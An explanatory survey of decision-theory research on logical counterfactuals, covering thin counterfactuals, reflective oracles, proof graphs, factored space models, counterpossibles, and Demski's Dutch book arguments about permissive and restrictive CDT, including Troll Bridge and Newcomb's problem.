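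Suppose crossing yields −10 when the agent explores and 10 when it crosses by choice, and staying always yields 0. If the agent never chooses to cross, its only evidence about crossing comes from exploration, so it values crossing at −10 and stays. If it always chooses to cross, then with ε = 0.1 it values crossing at (0.05 × −10 + 0.9 × 10)/0.95, or about 8.9, and crosses. In both cases, the agent's behaviour makes its prior true. Nisan's July test required an agent to do well in every such fixed point, so an agent that can get stuck on the near side fails. He suspected, though he hadn't worked this out, that an agent could escape by exploring at every stage of a logical inductor, because if the troll punished exploration at one stage, exploration at the stage before would still succeed.

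The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards you on heads only if you would have paid on tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the payment is $100 and the reward is $10,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs the agent $100.

Nisan thinks that his agent should pay, but says that it has only one of two types of updatelessness. Judging from the algorithm, the agent is updateless about its choice of rule but not about its choice of act. It chooses the rule using its prior, before it takes its observation into account. It then uses the observation to infer the hidden state and compares acts given that state. Once it knows that the coin came up tails, it sees no benefit in paying. An agent using UDT would pay because it also chooses its act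 using its prior.

Nisan had no result for the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. His definition of a thin counterfactual here covers only one-to-one codes between observations and combinations of state and exploration. He hoped a broader definition would let him state the problem, but he wasn't sure how the agent would then behave.

The agent still explores, although Nisan had called exploration a hack two months earlier. A commenter on the July post had asked why, if exploration is a hack, nearly all methods for the multi-armed bandit problem rely on it. In that problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts. A reply explains that the gambler explores to gain information for later rounds. In a single decision, exploration only keeps the counterfactuals defined.

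Finally, Nisan meant this proposal to replace his earlier one based on differential privacy, but he didn't carry it over to logical induction. He imagined that traders would need a licence to bet in a market for a particular thin counterfactual, and that the licence would forbid them to learn the price of the sentence stating which act the agent takes. For agents that are uncertain about logic, the missing extension to logical induction matters more than the other gaps. The environment in the proposal guarantees that there is a hidden state, that exploration is independent of it, and that one code is the true one, so the agent only has to find that code. But nobody has said what corresponds to the hidden state when the agent bets on a digit of π or against its own copy. Much the same difficulty defeated the earlier proposal.

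### Later work on reflective oracles

Reflective oracles have since received much attention, mostly for other purposes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to solve a problem about players who learn to predict each other. Such players need beliefs that give some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use, which is hard to arrange when every strategy is a best response to beliefs about the others. The paper uses a shared oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class.

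They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program's estimates can converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any point. This makes Nisan's idealisation a little more realistic. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle, but consider it sensible for a single agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. Nisan's agent needs only this weaker assumption.

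None of this helps to choose the counterfactual. In their framework, as in that of Fallenstein and colleagues, an environment is a function that takes the agent's act as an input. When a history has probability zero, the oracle may assign arbitrary probabilities to what comes next. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the probability of any history, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum 2026) also allows arbitrary values there. That is harmless in a theory of prediction, which is Kusum's subject, but an agent that compares acts needs exactly those values, and arbitrary ones help it no more than an undefined 0/0 would.

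*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) addresses the question of choice directly. Its agent follows a form of EDT and uses a reflective oracle to predict everything, including its own acts. The agent never divides by zero when it conditions on an act, because its prior gives some probability to every finite history. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent learns to give an act a probability very close to zero.

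He gives an example of an agent on an island that wants to reach another. It swims well, but it chooses one step at a time and isn't certain that it would swim once in the water. If it thinks it might let itself drown, it stays put and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth had offered a proof that an agent which sufficiently trusts itself does nearly as well as possible, but he later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue acts it doesn't take. Nisan's agent tends to overvalue them instead. In his environment, a rule that undervalues a good act loses to the true rule, while a rule that overvalues a bad one may win a small share of the time.

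*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the prisoner's dilemma that Nisan left open. Its agents predict their own actions and those of others together, and treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. An agent that knows it faces an identical copy cooperates. The link between the two choices needn't be a special assumption. A prior that favours simple worlds also favours worlds whose inhabitants resemble each other, because such worlds have shorter descriptions.

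Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their own agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own act. The only such equilibrium in this game is for both agents to defect. Agents with reflective oracles can therefore cooperate with a copy or defect against it, depending on whether their designers let the copy's act vary with the agent's.

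## Can logic or mathematics supply the missing structure?

If mathematical facts depended on one another in a fixed order, as a lamp depends on its switch, designers wouldn't have to choose whether a copy's act varies with the agent's. The arrows in Pearl's models provide such an order by showing which variables to recompute after a change and which to leave alone. A commenter on *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* thought people had looked for something like causality in logic and found nothing useful, but people have kept trying.

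In 1998 David Galles and Pearl stated three axioms for causal counterfactuals. Effectiveness is the rule that X holds when we suppose X. Composition is the rule that if supposing X would bring about W, then supposing both X and W gives the same results as supposing X alone. Reversibility is the rule that if supposing X and W would bring about Y, and supposing X and Y would bring about W, then supposing X alone would bring about Y.

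We can read "if X, then Y would hold" as "one can prove that X implies Y", as the proof-searching agents do. This reading satisfies effectiveness and composition, but it can violate reversibility. For example, if calculators in Paris and Tokyo agree, then the Paris one showing 5 implies that the Tokyo one shows 5, and vice versa, but their agreement alone implies neither. Effectiveness and composition also don't rule out the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. A logical counterfactual can therefore share much of the form of a causal one and still be useless for making decisions.

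### Holding the simpler sentence fixed

One commenter on Nisan's post proposed ordering logical sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed whenever two can't both stay fixed. "The coin shows tails" is simpler than "the guess differs from the coin", so the coin stays as it fell. The commenter concedes that the ordering reverses if we treat the difference as basic, and compares choosing an ordering to choosing axioms. He cares more about having a model without loops, and suggests checking afterwards whether the ordering matters. It does matter for the coin, because the two orderings give opposite answers. Someone else suggested averaging over the orderings, but that would give only even odds that a coin known to show tails would still show tails.

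Measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description makes it less arbitrary, because switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) applies a related idea to the distance between possible worlds. For the coin, the fixed amount from switching languages could easily outweigh the few symbols that separate the two descriptions. The measure works better for a digit of π, because defining "my guess differs from the digit" requires describing the whole agent. That definition could be simpler only in a language with the agent's program already built in.

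However, a simple fact can depend on a complicated one. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state, but its proof relies on a much longer statement about elliptic curves. If we supposed that statement false, we would keep the theorem under this ordering, even though we had lost our reason to believe it. In Newcomb's problem, "the predictor expected one box" is shorter than "the prediction matched the act", so the agent would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes. Causal decision theorists also recommend taking both boxes, but the relative length of two sentences is a poor reason to do so. Before an agent could rely on simplicity, someone would have to show that simpler facts tend not to depend on more complicated ones.

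### Proofs as paths through a graph

Proofs seem more promising, because they show what a statement depends on. Bunthut's forum post *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to imitate Pearl's method using a graph with statements as nodes and inferences as edges. One obstacle is that a statement may have several proofs, and an inference may need several premises. The arrows into a node can't represent both alternative proofs and premises that are all needed at once. Another obstacle is that the graph has loops, so the result of recomputing it after a change may depend on the route taken.

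To deal with multiple premises, Bunthut borrows a version of logic from Donald Hobson's *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, in which each step replaces part of a statement with something equivalent. For example, we can replace "true" with "*p* or not *p*", and then replace *p* with "not not *p*". Inferring *q* from the two premises *p* and "*p* implies *q*" becomes a series of steps from the single statement "*p*, and *p* implies *q*" to "*p* and *q*". A proof is then a path from "true" to the theorem, and looking for one is like searching an infinite maze.

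To reason from a false supposition, we have to block some of these paths. Blocking a single statement doesn't work, because a proof can go around it through its double negation. Bunthut therefore chooses a barrier, a set of statements with no unnecessary members, such that every proof of the target statement passes through at least one of them. We then suppose each statement in the barrier true or false, ban the steps that led into the barrier, and start again from what we have supposed. If we can now prove the target without proving a contradiction, the target would have been true, and if we can prove its negation instead, it would have been false.

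A commenter suggested using a hypergraph, where one edge can join several nodes, instead of restricting each step to one premise. Bunthut thinks the restriction is useful because everything beyond the barrier must then pass through it. A step with two premises could combine the supposition with an ordinary fact from the near side, and it isn't clear that the two could be kept apart.

Bunthut calls the proposal "not workable as is". It defines what follows from a supposition about a whole barrier, but an agent wants to suppose a single statement, such as "my program returns 1". Someone must choose a barrier for that statement and decide which of the barrier's members to make false, and different choices may give different answers. Bunthut hopes that a few restrictions would make the remaining choices all give the same answer, but accepts that the statement may not settle the answer without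 more context.

Another difficulty is that replacements work both ways, so the edges have no direction. Only the starting point provides an order, and it depends on our axioms. In plane geometry, for example, the parallel postulate and the statement that a triangle's angles add up to 180° each follow from the other, given the remaining axioms, so either can be the assumption and the other the theorem. Hobson hopes to avoid depending on one choice of formalism by averaging over equivalent theories. For example, a theory of whole numbers with symbols for adding and subtracting one is equivalent to a theory with symbols for adding two, subtracting three and adding five, because one can add one by adding two twice and subtracting three. But Hobson weights the theories by simplicity, which brings back the problem of choosing a measure of simplicity.

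The graph does suggest why a logical inductor that has run only briefly often gives sensible answers to logical counterfactuals. If a consequence is closer to the supposition than to the axioms, the inductor probably finds the path from the supposition first.

One could also draw an arrow from one fact to another whenever the first is a reason for the second. If 2 divided 17, then 17 wouldn't be prime, but if 17 weren't prime, it wouldn't have to be 2 that divided it. This gives a direction, but one version then reverses the truth of everything downstream of a change, including facts that shouldn't change. For example, one reason 12 isn't prime is that 2 divides it, but if 2 didn't divide it, 12 still wouldn't be prime, because 3 does. We would have to recompute each fact from all its reasons, as Pearl does with causes. The proposal also doesn't define what counts as a reason.

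### Suppositions that the agent doesn't know to be false

A different proposal is that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if its supposition is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. Roughly, an agent explicitly knows a fact if it can produce the fact with almost no calculation.

For example, an agent that hasn't tried to factorise 3,871 may suppose that it is prime and infer that 7,742 has exactly four divisors. When the agent discovers that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79, the supposition is no longer valid, so the agent discards it and every conclusion drawn from it. The agent never reasons from something it knows to be false, so it doesn't conclude that every statement is true. By contrast, supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 would affect almost every sum the agent knows, because it can rewrite those sums to include 2 + 2.

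This criterion determines what an agent may suppose, but not what follows from the supposition. An onlooker who hasn't seen which bill the woman took may suppose that she took the $1, but the criterion doesn't determine whether he should imagine a buyer nearby. It also doesn't determine which of Nisan's two rules to use for someone who hasn't yet looked at the coin.

It also doesn't prevent the five-and-ten problem. Until the agent chooses, it doesn't know that it won't take the $10, so it may validly suppose that it does. If it then finds the short proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, it takes the $5 without breaking the rule. After the choice, the supposition is no longer valid, so the agent can't ask whether the $10 would have been better. The agent still needs a way to tell which consequences to believe before it chooses.

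### Reading order from independence

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) try to derive an order among variables from independence instead of proof. They point out that causal graphs work badly when some variables are exact functions of others, as often happens in mathematics and computer programs. In a factored space, every possible outcome is a combination of values of separate factors, just as every square on a chessboard is a combination of a row and a column. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

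If the factors are the guess and the coin, each has only itself in its history, while "guess differs from coin" has both. The guess and the coin are therefore structurally independent, and both are before the difference. The main text of the paper doesn't define counterfactuals, but an obvious rule would be to change the factor for the guess, leave the other factor alone and recompute everything else, which would leave the coin's result the same. We could also use the guess and the difference as the factors. The difference would then be before the coin, and the same rule would change the coin's result.

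We can sometimes infer from the probabilities which factors to use. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent if and only if they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. An independence that comes from the structure should therefore still hold when the probabilities change, as long as the factors stay independent. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) contains an earlier version of this theorem.

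If you guess independently of the coin, a bias in your guess makes the difference depend on the coin, just as the bias in the 90 per cent coin made it depend on your guess.

| | Guess and coin | Guess and difference | Coin and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | independent | independent | independent |
| Coin 90% heads, guess fair | independent | dependent | independent |
| Coin fair, guess 60% heads | independent | independent | dependent |
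| Coin 90% heads, guess 60% heads | independent | dependent | dependent |

So a biased coin rules out the model whose factors are the guess and the difference, and with it the silly rule. If the guess is also biased, the guess and the coin are the only two of these variables that can be the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar example with two coins but name the wrong pair. They write that a coin with a 51 per cent chance of one side is no longer independent of the XOR of the two coins. The biased coin is still independent of the XOR as long as the other coin is fair, but the other coin becomes dependent on the XOR.

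The same idea helps with Nisan's kernel definition, which readmitted the silly answer for the 90 per cent coin by adding three hidden states. If the guess and the hidden state are the factors, the coin depends on both, and it is statistically independent of the guess only because the two rare states have exactly the same probability. If their probabilities were 0.11 and 0.09 instead of 0.1 each, the guess would be evidence about the coin. Causal researchers often assume that independence doesn't result from such coincidences, an assumption they call faithfulness. Anyone who accepts faithfulness has a reason to hold the biased coin fixed, regardless of what the agent wants.

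This fails in the case that concerned Nisan, where the parity of a distant digit of π replaces the fair coin. The third row of the table shows that biasing the guess doesn't help. We could bias a coin by bending it and see which independence survives, but we can't bias a digit. The inductor's probability for the digit changes as it calculates, but an agent that uses the inductor will probably change its guess as well, and the two may then become dependent.

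The theory also doesn't pick a unique model. Every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and may have many others. If an agent and its copy always act alike, one factor could determine both acts, and changing it would change both, as an FDT agent assumes. But the same kind of model fits the colours of the two pink calculators, which match only by coincidence. To use factored spaces, an agent would need evidence to tell these cases apart, as well as a definition of counterfactuals.

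### Counterpossibles and impossible worlds

Philosophers have debated suppositions that couldn't be true for reasons that have little to do with decision theory. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, meaning that he had used a ruler and compasses to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. This is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, compare two claims about it:

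- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

The first seems false and the second true. Both are true on the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, because in no possible world does Hobbes succeed and the consequence fail. Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true in this empty way. Timothy Williamson defends it partly because it preserves a strong logic. Huang and Wen object that vacuism has trouble with proofs by contradiction and with thought experiments in metaphysics, since it doesn't distinguish a serious hypothesis from an absurd one.

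Vacuism doesn't help an agent compare acts, for the same reason that material implication doesn't. An agent could still accept vacuism about ordinary language and use some other conditional to make decisions, so this doesn't refute Williamson.

Daniel Nolan lets some counterpossibles be false by adding impossible worlds, where impossible things happen. He also proposes that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Ordinary counterfactuals then keep their usual logic, since impossible worlds matter only when the supposition is impossible. Williamson's concern about losing strong rules of inference also has a partial answer. According to Huang and Wen, French proved that every theorem of the vacuist's logic can be translated into a theorem of the non-vacuist's by adding the condition "if the supposition is possible".

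Huang and Wen think it is a mistake to treat all impossible worlds alike. It is metaphysically impossible for gold to have atomic number 50, but we can reason about it with ordinary logic, and they think gold would still be a metal. They therefore put such cases in worlds where classical logic holds. They put outright contradictions in "anti-logical" worlds, where the truth of each sentence is assigned separately, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

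A selection function then picks the relevant worlds for each supposition, and the counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of them. The function has to satisfy a few conditions. For example, the supposition must be true in every world the function picks, and if the supposition is logically possible, classical logic must hold in those worlds too. An extended version of the system also requires the function to pick at least one world. Beyond such conditions, the function can be almost anything.

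An agent needs much more structure than this system provides. If its program returns 1 instead of 100 in a world where classical logic still holds, some fact about arithmetic or about the program must be different there, but the system doesn't determine which. One selection function might pick worlds where the predictor makes a different prediction, while another might pick worlds where the prediction stays the same, and both can satisfy the system's conditions. Huang and Wen prove that their logic is decidable, so a computer can check whether an inference is valid. But a valid inference has to hold for every permitted selection function, so the agent can't use this check to choose among them.

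An agent that is uncertain about logic would also have trouble using Nolan's ranking. Only the act it will take is possible, because every alternative contradicts its program, so the agent can't tell which worlds are possible until it has worked out its choice. It would need a version of the ranking it could use before then.

### If 13 were not prime

The philosophers Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley come closer to Pearl's method by applying structural equations to mathematics. They want to explain how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. They change the mathematical fact, keep as much else fixed as they can without creating a contradiction, and trace the effects into the physical world.

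Their example concerns North American cicadas that emerge every 13 years. Biologists have suggested that a life cycle with a prime number of years helps the insects avoid predators with shorter cycles. Suppose all the species emerge together in year 0. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle would then meet predators with cycles of 2, 3, 4 and 6 years every time they emerged. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet the 2-year predators only once every 26 years, and the 6-year predators only once every 78.

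A simple model has two equations. One makes the cicadas' meetings with predators depend on the factors of 13, and the other makes the success of the 13-year cycle depend on those meetings. Suppose that 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. If we keep both equations, predators with 2-year and 6-year cycles appear every time the cicadas emerge. The 13-year cycle then loses much of its advantage, and the cicadas probably wouldn't have evolved it. In this model, "if 13 were not prime, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" is true because of the dependence the equations describe, just as a causal counterfactual would be.

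It is hard to change one product and keep the rest of mathematics. Suppose 2 × 6 were 13. Since 2 × 6 is also 6 + 6, which is 12, we would have to conclude that 12 equals 13. We can avoid this by no longer treating multiplication as repeated addition, much as Pearl cuts the arrows into a variable before changing it. The calendar can then follow either operation without contradiction, but the choice changes the answer about the insects. If the predators' years follow the altered multiplication, they appear in year 13 with the cicadas, and the 13-year cycle loses its advantage. If we find their years by repeatedly adding two, they appear in years 12 and 14 and miss the cicadas, so the cycle keeps its advantage.

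Baron, Colyvan and Ripley want to account for an explanation that people already find convincing, so they can use the biological explanation as a guide. An agent in Newcomb's problem has no such guide, and whether it takes one box or both depends on whether an equation links the prediction to its program's output. The agent can easily compute the answer once it has the equations, but it needs a way to find out which mathematical facts belong in which equations.

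## Can counterfactuals be subjective beliefs bound only by coherence?

Researchers who search for the right equations assume that they exist, which Demski came to doubt. In his view, an agent has beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently, much as it has beliefs about tomorrow's weather. A theory of counterfactuals then only needs to rule out irrational combinations of beliefs.

Demski's model is probability theory. Two people can give rain tomorrow different probabilities and both be rational. But nobody should give 70 per cent to rain and 70 per cent to no rain, because that violates the coherence constraint that P(not A) must equal 1 − P(A). Demski thinks that anyone who had insisted on finding the objectively correct probabilities first would have struggled to discover the axioms, and that people looking for the correct logical counterfactuals have made this mistake. He credits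 the outlook to Sam Eisenstat, who devised Troll Bridge. Demski was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which reported in its newsletter in 2021 that he had considered the problem "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from some mathematics.

### One axiom

Demski calls the most liberal version permissive CDT. He uses "CDT" here for any theory that compares acts by counterfactuals, whether causal or logical. If C(A | B) means that A would hold given B, the one axiom is

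C(A | B) ∧ B → A.

If B is true and A would hold given B, then A is true. Suppose you have guessed heads and the covered coin shows tails. This condition rules out believing that the coin would show heads if you guessed heads. It is half of the centering principle, and it excludes the kernel rule that gave a coin known to show tails a 50% chance of heads given the guess you actually made.

The axiom doesn't restrict beliefs about the guess you didn't make, because B is then false and the formula holds whatever A is. Both of Nisan's rules satisfy it. You could even believe both that the coin would have shown heads and that it would have shown tails. Demski considers another axiom that would exclude such pairs, but he is wary of adding much ordinary logic, because every answer would then again follow from a supposition the agent knows is false.

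The axiom is more useful to an agent that can act, because the agent can make B true and see what happens. If it believes that the $10 bill would pay nothing, it can take the bill and find out. Permissive CDT doesn't require random exploration, which could be disastrous. The agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it.

Permissive CDT also lets an agent cross the troll's bridge. The circular proof relies on the agent not crossing once it has proved that crossing is bad. But the permissive agent compares counterfactual values, and it can prove that crossing implies −10 without believing that it would get −10 if it crossed, so it can still expect 10 and cross.

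Demski nevertheless thinks that permissive CDT is wrong, because it allows beliefs that a bookie can exploit.

### Bets against an agent with two expectations

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. Someone who assigns a probability of 70 per cent to rain and 70 per cent to no rain would pay 70 cents for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.40 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

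Demski looked for a similar argument against agents whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. He gave an example in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, asked how to generalise it in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, and published a broader argument in 2020.

A small version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the broader argument. The predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Suppose the agent holds the prediction fixed when it compares acts, and thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. It therefore gives the opaque box an even chance of holding $10.

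| | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $5 |
| Take both | $1 | $6 |

Before the agent chooses, a bookie offers it a ticket for $2. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays the contents minus $5, which is a $5 gain if the box is full and a $5 debt if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays nothing. The agent isn't acting yet, so it values the ticket using conditional probabilities. Conditional on taking one box, it is certain that the box is full, so it values the ticket at 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 and buys it.

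While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for $1. The agent now treats the prediction as fixed. It thinks that if it takes one box, it is as likely to owe $5 as to gain $5, and that if it takes both, the ticket pays nothing. Either way, the ticket's expected value is zero, so the agent sells. Whatever it then chooses, it ends up $1 poorer than if it had made the same choice without trading with the bookie.

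In general, let cdt(*a*) and edt(*a*) be the counterfactual and conditional expectations for an act *a*. The bookie sells a ticket on the difference between the actual utility and cdt(*a*). Before the choice, the ticket is worth

P(*a*) · |edt(*a*) − cdt(*a*)|,

and during the choice it seems to be worth nothing. The bookie needs no inside information, since the agent knows all three quantities too.

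The argument assumes that the agent gives the act a probability above zero, and that it bets by its conditional expectations beforehand and by its counterfactual ones while choosing. It also assumes that the bets don't change how likely the agent is to do each act, although a ticket that pays for taking one box might seem a reason to take it. Demski suggests making the stakes tiny, but concedes that this isn't fully convincing. The agent must also not expect some unrelated disaster to follow from buying the ticket, and it must value the ticket by what it might pay, ignoring the later sale.

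### An agent that sees the second bet coming

An agent that knows the bookie's plan can avoid this loss by not buying the $2 ticket, because it foresees that it would later sell it for $1. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the same weakness in schemes that let a buyer undo a purchase for a fee, and constructs one that works even if the buyer knows all the rules.

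A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. She has put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. A box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of being full, so he loses 25 cents on average. But a follower of CDT treats the contents as fixed. He knows that at least one box is full whatever she predicted, so he must give one of them a probability of at least one half, which makes him value that box at $1.50 or more and buy it.

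Now suppose that the day before the sale, the seller offers to cancel it for a 20-cent fee. The buyer knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents by it, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. He would also pay if he followed EDT on the first day, as long as he expected to follow CDT on the next.

The buyer might try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin, but under orthodox CDT this is never strictly better than simply picking a box, and the seller can empty the boxes if she sees him toss the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that she can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, given suitable amounts in the boxes. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

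Demski's original example also works when the agent foresees the second offer. A traveller can stay in Damascus or run, and Death has predicted which he will do and is waiting there. The traveller, who follows CDT, thinks he has an even chance of escaping whatever he does. Along with his choice, he can pay 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if he survives. He expects to gain 0.5 from the ticket, so he buys it. Once he has acted, he is sure that he will die, so he accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He loses 0.5 whether or not he survives. Knowing about the second offer doesn't help him, because he will get it whether or not he buys the ticket.

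A causal decision theorist can also deny that CDT recommends the losing acts. Schwarz does this in *A dutch book against CDT?* for a related case of Ahmed's. You can press a button, which pays you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you not to press it and costs you $1 if she expected you to. Afterwards, you can bet that she was right, winning 50 cents if she was and losing $1.50 if she wasn't. You trust her, so you will take the bet. If you think she probably expected you to press, CDT seems to recommend pressing, and you then lose 50 cents whatever she predicted.

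Schwarz replies that your beliefs about the prediction should change as you deliberate. If you settle on not pressing, you become confident that the predictor foresaw this, so you expect to win 50 cents and have no reason to change your mind. Settling on pressing may also be stable, but you then expect to lose 50 cents. A version of CDT that chooses the best stable state therefore avoids the loss.

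He adds that pressing may not be stable, depending on whether you would still have trusted the predictor if you hadn't pressed. If you would have thought her wrong, you would have declined the bet and lost nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents. This defence doesn't apply to the seller's two boxes, because a buyer who settles on buying neither becomes confident that each is full, and then wants one.

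### An agent that knows what it will do

The assumption that every act has nonzero probability is harder to defend. An agent that is certain to take both boxes places no value on a ticket on taking one box, so the bookie can't sell it. The argument then shows only that the two expectations must agree for the act the agent takes, which the permissive axiom already more or less requires.

In a critique that MIRI also reported, Alex Mennen asked where the probabilities of the other acts come from. Suppose they come from exploration. The agent in the small Newcomb's problem intends to take both boxes, but 10 per cent of the time something forces it to take one, and the predictor foresees when this will happen. The agent's counterfactual expectation for taking one box is $1, while its conditional expectation is $10. A ticket that pays the contents minus $1 if the agent takes one box is therefore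 worth 90 cents before the agent acts.

Suppose the agent buys the ticket for 40 cents and plans to take both boxes and sell the ticket for 20 cents. If it carries out this plan, it loses 20 cents. If exploration interrupts the plan, the agent still has the ticket and gains $8.60. The agent gains 68 cents on average, so this isn't a Dutch book. Mennen adds that if the agent could decide about the sale even while exploring, it would keep the ticket.

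Demski grants that the bookie doesn't exploit such an agent. But he treats CDT as a standard for judging any agent's choices, even if the agent doesn't fully follow it, and objects that this standard recommends a losing pair of trades. He also points out that an agent can be unsure of its act without exploring, because it may not have finished the calculation that determines the act. A logical inductor doesn't know in advance exactly which act it will rate highest. This second reply is stronger because it describes an agent that really does choose whether to sell.

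Mennen also considers an agent that is unsure what it will do because it expects to learn something before choosing. Its expectations may change by then, so a ticket based on the old expectations may still seem worth something later. A ticket based on the new expectations pays only if the agent takes an action it then considers second best, and it knows it won't do that.

A commenter called Diffractor raised a related problem with a cosmic ray. An agent can go left for 0 or right for −10. It goes right only if a ray hits it and makes it do so, and the hit lowers its payoff by another 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, and its conditional expectation is −1,010. Suppose a bookie sells the agent a bet for 1 that pays 12 if it goes right without being hit. Going right is now worth 1, so the agent does it deliberately, and going right is no longer evidence of a ray.

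Demski answered with an example whose stakes are too small to change the agent's choice. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, a ticket that pays 2 for going right after a hit is worth two millionths, and the agent buys it for one millionth. When the agent decides to go left, it thinks the ticket can't pay, and sells it for a tenth of a millionth. But a ray that overrides the agent's choice of direction might override the sale too. Another commenter made this point with an example in which a seizure makes the agent press a button. If the agent counts only its decision as the act, and the seizure as something that happens afterwards, it sees that its insurance could still pay, so it keeps the insurance.

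### How much a Dutch book proves

Demski had his own doubts about this argument in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a January 2019 post whose direction he later stopped endorsing. The bets exploit a conflict between what the agent prefers before choosing and what it prefers while choosing. EDT also leads to such conflicts, for instance in counterfactual mugging, so it is not obvious why this one kind should count against CDT. Demski thought the argument might instead favour UDT.

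By 2020 he had a partial answer. If payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, and not on what it would do in other situations, a follower of EDT has no reason to bind its later self. The ordinary Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but a follower of CDT would still choose to bind itself beforehand to take one box.

Philosophers also disagree about which Dutch books reveal irrationality. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On her account, the arguments for the probability axioms succeed, but the one for Reflection, a principle linking present beliefs to expected future ones, fails. Demski therefore can't assume that his own Dutch book argument succeeds because the arguments for the axioms do.

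*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) examines CDT using Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how probable a coin toss should seem to someone who wakes without knowing whether this is her first awakening. Combined with an earlier result of Hitchcock's, it gives a Dutch book against followers of CDT, whichever standard answer they accept. The paper argues that the fault lies in CDT letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible, such as getting $11 by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. This diagnosis is awkward for Demski too, because he wants counterfactuals to remain defined for acts the agent knows it won't do.

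### Why the permissive agent may never learn

Demski's other complaint about permissive CDT doesn't depend on a bookie. Suppose the agent plays the small Newcomb's problem repeatedly and uses a logical inductor whose traders bet on what each act would pay. Most of the money belongs to traders who hold the prediction fixed. A minority believe that one box would always pay $10 and both would always pay $1. The minority are right about every act the agent takes, so one would expect them to get rich. But if the agent is equally likely to do either act, the prices move like this:

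| Claim | Price before | After it takes one box | After it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one box would pay | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| What both would pay | $6 | $11 | $1 |

The minority buy the first claim and sell the second. When the agent takes one box, the minority gain $5 on the first claim. But the majority conclude that the opaque box was full and that both boxes would have paid $11, so the minority lose $5 on the second. When the agent takes both boxes, the minority lose $5 on the first claim and gain $5 on the second. With ordinary conditional bets, they would get a refund on the claim about the act that didn't happen and keep their $5.

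Demski presented this as a conjecture. A commenter argued that when traders disagree about something nobody will observe, a range of prices is possible. If the price of the unobserved claim did not change, the minority would profit after all. Demski hoped this was right. Eisenstat had once argued that the agent's beliefs were reasonable if it suspects that the predictor rewards taking one box only as an experiment, but he later accepted the Dutch book argument.

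### Equal in practice, calculated separately

Demski's own proposal, restrictive CDT, adds constraints that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. In this sense, CDT and EDT should agree. But the agent doesn't calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities, and the two may differ in situations that never arise.

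This difference blocks the Troll Bridge proof. Suppose both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so a bookie has nothing to exploit. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10.
2. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, because conditional probabilities respect proofs.
3. The counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so the agent can still cross because crossing looks best.
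4. This isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.
5. A proof that crossing gives −10 therefore wouldn't make it true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

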